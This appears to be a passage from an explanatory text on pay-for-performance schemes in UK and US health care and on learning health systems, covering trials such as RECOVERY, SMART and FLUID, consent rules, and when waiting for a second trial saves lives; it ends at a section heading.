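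The Houston hospital tried to promote thiazides itself. For ten and a half months, its general medicine staff produced pocket cards, posters, lectures and reminders, and reviewed their own prescribing. The share of their patients on a thiazide rose by 9.1 percentage points, against 5.8 in the hospital's other clinics. The difference amounts to about 115 patients, and the project took 2,131 hours of staff time, or roughly 18 hours per additional patient. This understates the project's efficiency, because the other clinics had borrowed some of the materials and were running their own campaign.

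Switching one patient from amlodipine to a thiazide saved the hospital about $250 a year, so the effort could eventually have paid for itself. In August 2003 the staff heard that a senior official would return to each hospital whatever it saved by using thiazides. They discussed hiring another clinician with the money, but Ashton and colleagues report that it never came.

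## Paying clinicians and hospitals for recommended care

The Houston staff lowered their hospital's drug bill but never received the share of the savings they had heard about. Pay-for-performance contracts include such a reward and tie it to measured quality of care. A government or insurer picks practices it wants patients to receive, counts how many patients receive them, and pays doctors or hospitals according to the count. In principle, this gives cheap, unpatented treatments a sponsor who will pay for their use. The schemes have usually raised the measured numbers for a year or so, but it is much less clear that they have made patients healthier.

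### How a scheme works

The United Kingdom started one of the world's largest pay-for-performance schemes, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), in April 2004. It covers general practices, which are typically small, doctor-owned businesses that treat patients under contract to the National Health Service (NHS). Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* and report that its first version had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20% to 25% of a practice's income.

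NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) sets out the current arithmetic. Each indicator has a group of eligible patients, a lower and an upper threshold, and a number of points that convert into money:

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

The indicator for blood pressure control in people under 80 with high blood pressure is worth up to 38 points. A practice earns nothing if 40% or fewer of these patients are at or below the target pressure, and all 38 points if 85% or more are. A practice with 200 such patients, 140 of them at or below the target, has achieved 70% and earns 25.3 points. Points depend only on the percentage achieved on 31 March.

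Practices can also remove a patient from the calculation if the treatment is unsuitable, if the patient declines it after a discussion, or if she doesn't answer two invitations sent at least a week apart. Suppose 20 of the 60 patients above the target don't answer. The practice's achievement is now 140 out of 180, or 78%, and it earns 31.9 points although nobody's blood pressure has changed. But without this rule, doctors would lose money by respecting a refusal or by sparing a patient a drug she can't tolerate. NHS England requires a recorded reason for each exception and forbids blanket ones.

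Besides offering bonuses, a payer can impose penalties, as Medicare does on hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days of going home. It can refuse to pay some costs, such as those added by treating certain infections that patients catch in hospital. It can also pay for a treatment whose benefits are uncertain only if patients join a study of it, so that its spending produces evidence about the treatment.

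The readmission penalties have caused the sharpest argument. A hospital can avoid them by caring for patients better after discharge, or by refusing to readmit patients who need hospital care. Researchers have disagreed over whether the penalties raised deaths after discharge.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

The best-known theoretical reason for caution comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). Their model explains why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. Workers divide limited time among several tasks. If the employer rewards one task, workers give up more by spending time on the others, so they put less effort into whatever the employer can't measure.

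Suppose a GP has ten hours a week to divide between checking blood pressure, which the payer measures, and listening to patients with vague new symptoms, which it doesn't. Spending h hours on either task produces 20h − h² units of health, so the first hour produces 19 units and the fifth produces 11. If she cares only about her patients' health, she will spend five hours on each. The table shows how she divides her time if a bonus makes her give more weight to the health she produces by checking blood pressure.

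| Bonus | Hours on blood pressure | Hours on new symptoms | Health from blood pressure care | Health from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Blood pressure care counts 1.5 times as much | 6 | 4 | 84 | 64 | 148 |
| Blood pressure care counts 3 times as much | 7.5 | 2.5 | 94 | 44 | 138 |

The payer sees only the blood pressure results, which improve by 12% with the moderate bonus and 25% with the large one. Patients are worse off with either bonus, and much worse off with the large one.

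The example assumes that the GP was already dividing her time well. If she had been spending only three hours on blood pressure, total health would have been 142, and a bonus that moved her to five hours would have raised it to 150. The example also fixes her hours at ten, but a practice could spend its bonus on a nurse and do more of both tasks. Paying for a task therefore makes most sense when doctors are clearly neglecting it, and when the money adds staff as well as redirecting them.

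The British evidence fits the theory only weakly. Ho and colleagues looked at 19 indicators that never earned payment. After one year these were still on their earlier trend, and after three years they were 1.9 percentage points below it. Patients also reported slightly less continuity in their care. But all 19 indicators come from one study, and some studies found the opposite effect, where doctors extended the rewarded care to patients for whom they earned nothing.

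### Early gains on a rising trend

British practices were already improving before 2004, helped by national guidelines and professional education, so the better studies measure how far practice departed from the earlier trend. Ho and colleagues could do this for 83 indicators, and for 31 other indicators or later versions of indicators from which the government withdrew payment. The table gives the median change relative to the earlier trend, in percentage points.

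| Kind of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
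| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

Payment improved practices' performance quickly, but by the third year most were roughly where their earlier trends were already taking them. The three-year figure probably understates the effect, because performance can't rise past 100%. Ho's team had to drop 11 indicators whose earlier trends would have carried them past that limit, and others must have been close enough to it for the predictions to be too optimistic.

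In one of the most thorough single studies, Serumaga and colleagues (2011) analyzed seven years of monthly data on 400,000 patients with high blood pressure. The share of patients starting drug treatment was already rising slowly when the payments began, and the payments had no detectable effect on the quality of care. With monthly data on that many patients, a substantial effect would have been hard to miss. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* uses this study to show why the trend before the payments matters.

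Evidence on patients' health is mixed. Among hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent, those for conditions QOF covered fell by 2.7% relative to those for other conditions in the first year, and by 7.7% by the third. This is the most encouraging result in the review, but other policies targeted the same admissions in the same years and may explain some of the fall. Deaths from the conditions QOF covered fell no faster than expected from other countries' experience.

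### When the payments stop

Withdrawing payments gave a cleaner test of their effect than introducing them, because the measured care had levelled off by then and an existing upward trend could not be mistaken for the effect. In 2014 the scheme dropped many indicators. Minchin and colleagues (2018) followed 12 that lost their payment and six that kept it, from 2010 to 2017. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, compare those results with their own for people with serious mental illness. Both studies found that weight checks fell sharply as soon as payment for them ended, while checks of blood pressure and alcohol use, which were still paid for, hardly changed. Matias and colleagues also tracked weight checks after payment for them resumed, and concluded that the payments had caused the changes.

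Scotland then abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones. The last column of the table is based partly on its results.

Some of the falls probably reflect less recording rather than worse care. QOF counts a patient with no recorded blood pressure as having missed the target. Suppose 70 of a practice's 100 patients have well-controlled blood pressure. If the practice records readings for only 60 patients, and 42 of those are on target, it scores 42%. If it starts recording everyone's blood pressure because it is paid to, its score rises to 70%, then drops back when the payment ends and recording lapses, even though patients' blood pressure hasn't changed.

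The pattern across indicators also suggests that some of the decline was in recording rather than care. The largest losses were in complex tasks, some of which practices had never routinely written down before the scheme paid them to. Treatments, which appear in the prescribing record with or without an incentive, lost only 2.8 points. That is not decisive, since repeat prescriptions also tend to continue by themselves. Patients may well have missed eye checks and foot checks, and a payer can't tell missed care from missing records in the data it uses to calculate the payment. Ho and colleagues recommend measuring the effect independently.

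### Hospitals and randomised trials

The main American test in hospitals was the Premier demonstration, in which Medicare paid bonuses to participating hospitals for good scores. Jha, Joynt, Orav and Epstein (2012) compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 that only published their results. The data covered more than 6 million patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or heart bypass surgery, according to the abstract quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. The two groups had almost the same 30-day death rates at the start (12.33% and 12.4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pay for Performance May Not Improve Mortality Rates*), and the researchers found little evidence that the bonuses lowered deaths between 2003 and 2009.

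Earlier work had found modest gains in how often Premier hospitals delivered the recommended care. Better delivery may not save many lives if most patients were already getting the recommended care, and even when practice changes, the effect on patients can be small, as it was with the reminders described earlier.

In 2008, one region of England began a pay-for-performance scheme for hospitals. ECRI's *Decreases in 30-Day Inpatient Mortality Not Sustained in Pay-for-Performance Study* (2014) reports that deaths among emergency patients there fell by a clinically significant amount in the first 18 months. The follow-up study, *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England*, found that the reduction had not lasted at 42 months.

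Randomised trials are rarer because governments usually introduce payment everywhere at once. *The Effect of Financial Incentives on Quality Measures* describes one on diabetes care in general practice. After 12 months, the share of patients with blood pressure below the target had risen from 49.9% to 52.5% where doctors could earn the incentive, and had fallen from 51.2% to 49.0% where they couldn't. The 4.8-point difference between these changes is respectable, but could narrowly be due to chance (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.36). Testing of long-term blood sugar fell slightly in both groups. Ho and colleagues mention two more trials, one on high blood pressure in the United States and one on chlamydia screening in Australia, where the gains did not last after the payments ended.

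### Small sums, high baselines and gaming

Practices that start at 90% on an indicator have little room to improve, and QOF's designers had chosen indicators that doctors already accepted, so many were already high. Among Ho's indicators, those that started higher gained less after one year (correlation −0.77). This is partly because an indicator at 95% can't rise by ten points, but it also means that much of the money paid for care that patients were already getting.

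Another part of the recorded gains came from gaming. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that British blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and clustered at the target. The clustering suggests that people were rounding down, or measuring again until they got a reading that qualified for payment, though some doctors may also have treated patients more intensively as the deadline approached.

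Practices can also game the targets less visibly, by using exceptions to leave out patients who would lower their scores. *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* examined QOF+, a local programme that paid for higher targets on top of the national ones. Among stroke patients whom practices had excepted, diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) rose by 6.9 mm Hg. The analysis had many subgroups, so this result could be a fluke, and sicker patients are more likely to be excepted in the first place, but one would expect neglect to show up in this group.

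People who defend pay-for-performance reply that most schemes were badly designed and paid too little to change anything. Arnold Epstein, one of the Premier researchers, took this view in a statement from the Harvard School of Public Health. He said that "both the size of the incentives and the targets matter", and that Premier's payments were small and not mainly aimed at patient outcomes.

The best evidence that larger payments work better comes from Premier. In the paper by Jha and colleagues, as quoted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, the gains in recommended care were clearest at hospitals that could earn larger bonuses and at those with healthier finances or fewer competitors. But Jha's team found no sign that any of these hospitals did significantly better on outcomes. QOF also weakens the case for larger payments, because its payments were larger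 than those in most other countries and the extra improvement still faded. When QOF+ increased the incentives further, average systolic pressure in patients with high blood pressure rose by 1.8 mm Hg, although cholesterol improved slightly in those with heart disease.

The case for better targets is stronger. Performance on complex tasks with low starting levels improved by a median of 24 points in a year and was still 10 points ahead after three, although the results varied a lot by then. A payer that rewarded these tasks, and stopped paying for what nearly everyone already does, would probably get more improvement for its money. Ho and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that payment may also work better alongside outreach visits or audit and feedback.

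### England and the United States in 2025 and 2026

England has moved some way in that direction. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2025/26* permanently retired 32 indicators, worth 212 points and about £298 million. Nineteen of them had paid practices just for keeping a list of patients with a condition. About £100 million went into general funding, vaccination fees and cover for absent doctors. The other £198 million went to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke, and their upper thresholds rose. To earn full points for blood pressure in people under 80, a practice must now reach 85%, up from 77%.

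Some of the retired indicators paid for care rather than list-keeping, including a full physical health check for people with severe mental illness and a review of patients soon after a diagnosis of depression. Judging by what happened in 2014, recorded rates of both will fall. The same changes removed six modules that paid practices to take part in quality improvement projects. A few months later, Ho and colleagues suggested that such payments might engage doctors better than narrow targets.

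The next round added 18 points, worth about £25 million, according to NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*. At that rate the scheme's 582 points are worth roughly £800 million, or 6% of the total GP contract, a far smaller share than in 2004. The BMA, the doctors' union, says NHS England imposed the changes after the union's GP committee rejected the offer.

One change rewards improvement below the payment threshold. A practice that raised childhood measles vaccination from 50% to 60% used to earn nothing because payment started at 86%, so practices in poor areas had little reason to try. Such a practice can now earn 5 of the 18 points for the improvement alone. Another new indicator, introduced a quarter of a century after RALES, pays English GPs for giving heart failure patients all four recommended groups of drugs, one of which includes spironolactone.

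American doctors work under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which adjusts what Medicare pays them. According to ACAAI, a society of allergists, the 2026 weights are 30% for quality, 30% for cost, 25% for the use of electronic records and 15% for improvement activities. Doctors' scores for 2024 set their payments for 2026, according to the *2026 MIPS Payment Adjustment User Guide* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A score of 75 leaves payment unchanged, and a score of 18.75 or less cuts it by 9%.

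Bonuses are small because they have to be funded by penalties, and few doctors do badly. The median score for 2024 was 84, according to Healthmonix, which sells reporting software, and a perfect score earned a rise of only 1.05%. On $100,000 in Medicare payments, a perfect score would bring $1,050 and the median score about $380, two years after the work was done. MIPS can hurt a doctor who ignores it, but it offers almost no reward for going from good to excellent. Ordinary changes in fees matter more. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that rates will fall by an average of 2.31% in 2027, mostly because a temporary increase expires.

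In November 2026 CMS announced that the traditional version of MIPS will close after 2030. Doctors will then report on smaller sets of measures built around a speciality or condition, unless they join a larger payment programme. The largest such programme makes groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organisations, responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. In 2024, 75% of the 476 groups earned a share of savings, $4.1 billion in all, or about $11.5 million each, which could pay for nurses and software. CMS estimates that the groups also saved Medicare $2.5 billion, but it calculates this against projected spending, not against patients outside the programme, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds.

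MDinteractive, another reporting company, lists 20 quality measures that CMS is removing for 2027. Six had reached the end of CMS's process for retiring measures that nearly everyone scores highly on. Another is the share of patients with coronary artery disease who take a beta blocker after a heart attack or when their heart pumps weakly. CMS is dropping it because the organisation responsible for it no longer maintains it.

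## Learning health systems and trials built into routine care

Medicare measured and rewarded the use of beta blockers after heart attacks because of trials that began before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries. Hospitals treated millions of heart attack patients after those trials, but treating patients doesn't show whether a drug still works unless someone compares similar patients who did and didn't receive it. A learning health system makes these comparisons during routine care and uses the results to change that care.

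### The learning cycle

*An Analysis of the Learning Health System in Its First Decade* traces the term to a 2007 article by Lynn Etheredge, who wanted American health care to give better value without harsh cuts. Hospitals were replacing paper charts with electronic records, and Etheredge proposed building research databases from those records and tying payment to evidence-based protocols. At about the same time, the Institute of Medicine set out a similar vision that treated discovery as "a natural outgrowth of patient care", as quoted in *Exploring Patient Journey Mapping and the Learning Health System*.

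Friedman and colleagues divided the learning health system cycle into three stages: care becomes data, data become knowledge, and knowledge changes care. *VA's EHR transition and health professions trainee programs* applies these stages to US veterans' hospitals. A hospital that stocks two intravenous fluids, for example, could record which one each patient received, work out which patients did better, and then change the fluid that its order forms offer first. In this case the people who asked the question also control the order form, whereas the people who produce a result normally work for a different organisation from the doctors who use it.

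The cycle needs records that wards and clinics share, because a patient who leaves one hospital may die or fall ill again in another. It also needs a way to assign treatments at random that takes staff almost no time, because records alone can mislead, as the studies of beta blockers in ordinary care showed. Managers have to be willing to act on the results, even when they show that a favourite programme does nothing. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generating Knowledge from Best Care* adds that researchers should work inside the health system, with clinicians and managers helping to choose the questions.

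### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

When covid-19 reached British hospitals in early 2020, doctors had no proven drug for it and disagreed about steroids, which calm the immune system. Many guidelines advised against steroids, but up to half of patients in some groups were getting them. The RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and several other drugs on patients in ordinary NHS wards.

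The RECOVERY trial took nine days to set up, according to *It is unprecedented*, and 132 hospitals had joined by 3 April. Its designers borrowed from ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes much of ISIS-2's success to minimizing the work of enrolling patients. In RECOVERY, a doctor filled in a web form about the patient and ruled out any unsuitable drugs. The website then randomly assigned a treatment, and the doctor prescribed it. Staff completed one more form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days, and NHS records supplied much of the remaining data. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, which matters less when the outcome is death than when it is something like pain.

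*Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care alone. The table shows how many died within 28 days.

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Usual care | Dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| None | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| All patients | 25.7% | 22.9% |

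Doctors would have to treat about eight ventilated patients to avoid one death, or about 34 patients on oxygen alone. Among patients not receiving oxygen, the death rate was higher with the drug. This could be due to chance, but it was a good reason not to give the drug to everyone. A smaller trial might have found the overall benefit and missed the difference between these groups. The committee that monitored the results saw the same pattern on 28 May, and *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that this made complete follow-up important before any announcement.

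The investigators announced the result on 16 June 2020. UK guidelines changed the same day, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said dexamethasone would be part of standard NHS treatment from that afternoon, as Medical Xpress' *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020) reported. The government had been stockpiling the drug since March and had 200,000 courses ready. The first version of the journal article came out a month later, so NHS hospitals changed their practice based on a press release.

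Treatment changed more slowly than the guidelines did. *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) covered patients in 237 UK hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen received a steroid. The share jumped by about 20 percentage points at the announcement and then climbed until October, reaching 75% to 80% by January 2021. These figures are probably a little too high, because some patients were taking steroids for other conditions such as asthma. By comparison, beta blockers took about thirteen years to reach half of eligible Medicare patients.

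Uptake was uneven, as is common. Among patients with moderate or severe covid-19, 70.3% of those aged 80 or over received a steroid, compared with 87.5% of those under 50, and the gap remained after adjustment for how ill they were. Some of this caution was reasonable, since steroids can cause confusion and the trial's evidence for older patients was initially limited. Doctors also gave steroids to 15.3% of patients with no record of receiving oxygen, and this share did not change after the trial reported possible harm, so the advice to use the drug evidently spread better than the advice about when not to use it.

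### Why the change was so quick

Staff at 176 NHS organisations had been enrolling patients and prescribing dexamethasone in the trial, so the wards already had the drug and staff knew the dose. Doctors also had little room to object that the trial's patients were unlike their own, as they could with beta blockers, because the average age was 66 and 56% had another major illness. The health service that treated the trial's patients also bought the drug and was ready to issue instructions for its use.

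It is harder to show that participation in the trial caused the quick change. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that hospitals enrolled anywhere from 3% to 80% of eligible patients. If participation matters, the hospitals that enrolled the largest share should have adopted the drug fastest, but Närhi and colleagues did not make that comparison. They found a similar rise in its use in every NHS region. The result also changed treatment quickly in countries that did not take part, which suggests that much of the speed had other causes.

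Närhi and colleagues attribute the uptake of dexamethasone to the timing of the evidence, the publicity, the simplicity of the treatment and worldwide attention to the pandemic. A fifth to a quarter of hospital patients with covid-19 were dying, and no rival treatment had reduced deaths, so doctors did not have to give up a favourite drug. No company promoted dexamethasone, but government ministers and the news media did.

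The trial also had advantages that few others could expect. One disease filled the wards, so the trial enrolled 11,303 patients in under twelve weeks, and researchers had to track each patient's survival for only 28 days. Regulators approved studies unusually quickly, and emergency rules in England and Wales let researchers use medical records for urgent public health work without asking each patient.

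Even so, RECOVERY enrolled only 15% of the covid-19 patients in UK hospitals. Enrolling more of them would have produced an answer sooner, while hundreds of people were dying each day. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, a 2025 study, uses the dexamethasone result to argue that spending more on recruitment can be worth the money.

### Comparing fluids by the month

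A health system can also run such trials without an emergency. Hospitals give intravenous fluids to a large share of their patients, and for decades the usual choice was saline, which contains more chloride than blood. Some doctors suspected that the extra chloride damages the kidneys. Balanced fluids such as lactated Ringer's solution are closer to blood in composition.

*Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Critically Ill Adults* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2018) reports SMART, a trial that compared the two types of fluid at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Five intensive care units switched between the fluids each month for nearly two years. The ordering software told doctors which fluid their unit was using, asked about any reason to avoid it, and otherwise guided them to order it. Doctors could still order the other fluid for a patient who needed it. Switching let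 the researchers compare each unit with itself. If each unit had used one fluid throughout, then with only five units they could not have separated the effect of the fluid from differences between units.

Almost all the data came from routine records, which also helped the researchers plan. They had expected 22% of the saline patients to die, start dialysis or suffer lasting kidney damage within 30 days, but the units' records from the previous year showed a rate of about 15%, so they extended the trial. It eventually included 15,802 patients. One of these outcomes occurred in 15.4% of patients given saline and 14.3% of those given balanced fluids (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.99). That is about one fewer bad outcome for every 94 patients given balanced fluids. The result only just met the trial's threshold for statistical significance, and deaths alone did not differ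 significantly.

In 2019, Intermountain Healthcare, which runs hospitals in Utah and Idaho, acted on this trial and a companion trial at Vanderbilt. *Order Substitutions and Education for Balanced Crystalloid Solution Use* (Bledsoe, Peltan and colleagues, 2022) describes how it replaced saline in standard order forms and bedside carts, negotiated the same price for lactated Ringer's as for saline, and trained staff. Balanced fluids rose from 28% of all fluid given to 75% within 16 months. An alert also appeared when doctors ordered saline outside the standard forms, but it changed only 11.9% of those orders. As with generic drugs in Pennsylvania, most of the improvement seems to have come from changing the default.

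Bledsoe and colleagues also estimated that the change cut deaths and kidney problems by 2.2 percentage points, which is implausibly large. The rate actually fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The estimate compares 2.4% with a forecast of 4.6%, which assumes that a rising trend would have continued. NEJM Journal Watch notes that two later trials in critically ill patients found balanced fluids no better than saline at preventing death. Intermountain's patients probably lost nothing by the switch, since both fluids were in common use, but a health system that acts on its first results will sometimes make changes based on wrong ones.

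A Canadian trial called FLUID, published in June 2025, extended the method by switching whole hospitals. Seven hospitals in Ontario, with 43,000 patients in total, used one fluid for twelve weeks and then the other. The Ottawa Hospital's *Intravenous fluid study illustrates powerful, efficient approach for comparative clinical trials* puts the cost at under $10 a patient, compared with more than $1,000 in a conventional trial. The researchers had planned to include 16 hospitals, but the pandemic stopped the trial early.

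EMOttawa's *A Crossover Trial of Hospital-Wide Lactated Ringer's Solution versus Normal Saline* reports that 20.3% of patients died or returned to hospital within 90 days on lactated Ringer's, compared with 21.4% on saline. The adjusted difference was 0.53 percentage points in favor of lactated Ringer's, with a confidence interval from a 1.85-point benefit to a 0.79-point harm. Because the trial assigned whole hospitals to each fluid, that interval is about as wide as one from 15,000 individually assigned patients. At $10 per patient, researchers can afford to enroll more patients than an individually randomized trial would need, but they still need enough hospitals.

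### Testing reminders and phone calls at NYU

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, used random assignment to test whether its improvement programmes worked. Each year it made about 19,000 phone calls to patients who had just gone home, posted thousands of letters about overdue care, and showed doctors millions of alerts. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) reports that the group had no real idea until then whether any of this helped. The method resembles the implementation laboratories for feedback, but works for any routine programme that has many patients and an outcome that appears quickly and is already recorded.

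The team completed ten projects in its first year and gives results for seven:

| Programme | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about helping patients quit smoking | Three new versions, in 15,353 visits | More prescriptions when the alert mentioned that doctors could bill for counselling |
| Phone calls about annual check-ups | Successive scripts, 300 to 400 patients per round | More appointments with each round |
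| Letters about overdue care | Letter or none, 3,457 patients | No difference |
| Calls after leaving hospital | Call or none, 3,267 patients | No difference in returns to hospital or patients' ratings |
| Community health workers in the emergency department | Worker or none, 2,314 patients | No difference in later emergency visits or admissions |
| Flu vaccination alerts for nurses | New or old version, 91,168 alerts | No difference |
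| Waiting-room requests to complete a survey | Different messages, at least 3,000 visits per round | No difference |

Two of the seven projects led to an improvement. The others were useful too. For example, managers could stop sending the letters and save $25,000 a year. The flu project also showed that the alert had been wrongly appearing in the operating room. That project's design was flawed because the software assigned alerts by patient, so nearly every nurse saw both versions. In its next alert project, the team assigned alerts by practice instead.

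Horwitz and colleagues are too confident about some of the null results. If 15% of patients return to hospital within a month, a trial of 3,267 patients has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The phone calls could have cut returns by one percentage point without the trial detecting it, and at 19,000 calls a year that would mean 190 fewer patients returning. The calls may still not be worth their cost, but the trial does not show that they have no effect.

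The programme cost NYU less than $350,000 a year, and Horwitz and colleagues say it can pay for itself. They list gains of about $428,000, but $373,000 of that is extra billing for smoking advice, which patients and insurers pay. The advice would also lead to an estimated 1,842 more patients a year getting a prescription to help them quit, which is a better argument for the programme than the billing.

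### Consent and the line between research and improvement

These trials treated consent very differently, although all of them assigned patients' care by chance or something close to it.

| Trial | What alternated or varied by chance | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | Each patient's drug | Written, from the patient or a representative |
| SMART | The fluid used by an intensive care unit each month | Waived by the ethics board |
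| FLUID | The fluid used by a whole hospital for twelve weeks | Ethics board approved the trial, with no individual recruitment |
| NYU's projects | Letters, calls and alerts, by patient or practice | None, because the board classed them as quality improvement |

American rules define research partly by whether it aims to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. Research normally needs an ethics review and consent, or a formal waiver, while quality improvement usually does not. A manager can therefore switch every patient from saline to lactated Ringer's on a hunch without an ethics review. If she switches half of them and compares the results, she may need one, even though her patients face no greater risk and she learns whether she was right.

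The rule exists to stop institutions from exposing patients to risk for the benefit of others. Random assignment also replaces a doctor's choice for a particular patient. That loss is small when doctors were choosing by habit and can still override the assignment, as they could at Vanderbilt. It is larger for a new drug with unknown side effects, and NYU's fast route excludes tests of whether treatments are safe or effective.

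NYU's ethics board accepted the projects as quality improvement partly because they carried minimal risk and their lessons were likely to be local. Minimal risk is the better test, because whether a lesson applies at other hospitals has no bearing on patient safety. Horwitz and colleagues also register their projects publicly and want to share the results with other hospitals, which weakens the claim that the lessons are local.

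Withholding a programme from some patients also raises a question of fairness. NYU gave priority to programmes that could not reach everyone anyway. Its community health workers, for example, had been enrolling only 7% of eligible patients, and the trial chose patients at random instead of by convenience. Patients and staff could not opt out, and in 2019 the team was still looking for ways to tell them about the projects. Telling patients that the hospital tests its own procedures would address some of these concerns with little effort.

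### Whether learning health systems improve care

RECOVERY saved lives, but that doesn't show that a health system built around the learning cycle gives better care overall. Most writing on the subject does not test the idea. Pomare, Mahmoud and colleagues (2021), in *Learning health systems*, reviewed 272 publications from 2016 to 2020 and found that 65.1% contained no empirical study. Enticott, Johnson and Teede (2021), in *Learning health systems using data to drive healthcare improvement and impact*, began their review by noting that evidence of an effect on care or its outcomes was limited. Somerville, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation strategies and outcome measures for advancing learning health systems*, wrote that how to put the model into operation was still underexplored.

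The US Department of Veterans Affairs has one of the longest records of trying to build a learning health system. Its Quality Enhancement Research Initiative (QUERI), which began in 1998, pays researchers to work with the department's own clinics on getting proven care into use. Veterans' care improved in the years around its launch, but the department was also introducing electronic records and holding managers to quality targets, so it is hard to say how much QUERI contributed. A fair test of the learning health system model would need to compare many health systems with and without it over years.

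Poor data limit what such systems can learn. Routine records capture deaths and admissions well, but often miss pain, disability and whether a patient took the drug. Blood test results can be missing too. The Vanderbilt researchers needed an earlier reading to judge whether a patient's kidneys had got worse, and had to estimate it for about 11% of patients. Intermountain's researchers estimated it for 49% of patients before the change in fluids and 59% afterwards, and that difference alone could have altered the kidney results. NYU's record system also could not randomly assign patients to receive a phone call, so the team called those with odd record numbers.

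The low cost per patient can also be misleading because it leaves out the record systems and permanent staff that make cheap trials possible. NYU's programme began with a hospital trustee's donation. A small hospital may have neither the money nor enough patients to run its own trials, so it will have to rely on results from elsewhere. The trials of fluids show how uncertain a result from one centre can be. The best solution is to run the same simple trial in many hospitals at once, as RECOVERY did.

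That is difficult without an emergency. *The Learning Cycle method*, a 2026 paper, lists disconnected record systems, barriers between organisations and the slow production of evidence among the obstacles to learning health systems, and notes that decisions and research often follow different timetables. Some obstacles are more mundane. According to a March 2026 presentation from Duke Clinical Research Institute, the four hospitals in FLUID's pilot were meant to be ready within three months of ethics approval. Two were ready in 51 and 66 days, but another took 331 days because it had nowhere to store that much fluid until a sister hospital had finished its turn.

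## When delay protects patients, and how practices are withdrawn

Intermountain risked little by switching fluids on early evidence, because doctors already used both. A hospital that acts as quickly on a drug with unknown dangers takes a bigger risk. Patients die from the delay if the first trial was right and from early use if it was wrong. Morris and colleagues accept that some lags are necessary for this reason, so the shortest delay is not always the best one.

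### What a second trial is worth

Suppose one trial has found that a new drug prevents deaths, and 10,000 patients a year could take it. The drug will save 200 of them a year if the finding is right and kill 200 a year if it is wrong. A second trial would settle the question in two years. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over ten years, depending on how likely the first finding is to be right.

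| Policy | 50% likely | 70% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no second trial | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wait for the second trial, then adopt if it agrees | 800 | 1,120 | 1,440 |
| Adopt now, run the second trial, stop at once if it disagrees | 800 | 1,280 | 1,760 |
| Adopt now, run the second trial, take four more years to stop if it disagrees | 400 | 1,040 | 1,680 |

If the first finding is 70% likely to be right, adopting without a second trial saves 0.7 × 2,000 lives and loses 0.3 × 2,000, for an expected net gain of 800. Waiting gives up two years of benefit but avoids the harm, and saves an expected 0.7 × 1,600, or 1,120. The second trial therefore saves 320 more lives, even after counting the people who die while waiting for it. Adopting without a second trial is the better of these two policies only if the first finding is more than 83% likely to be right.

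The last two rows differ only in how fast doctors stop. At 70%, adopting early is better than waiting if doctors stop immediately, but worse if they take more than about two years and eight months. A health system that is slow to withdraw treatments should therefore be slower to adopt them.

The example assumes that adopting a wrong finding does as much harm as adopting a right one does good. Many treatments that fail are merely useless, which is a reason to adopt new ones faster. But doctors who already believe in a drug may refuse to let a trial withhold it, so early adoption can prevent the second trial. One solution is to give the new drug only within a trial.

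### Two heart drugs that corrected the heartbeat

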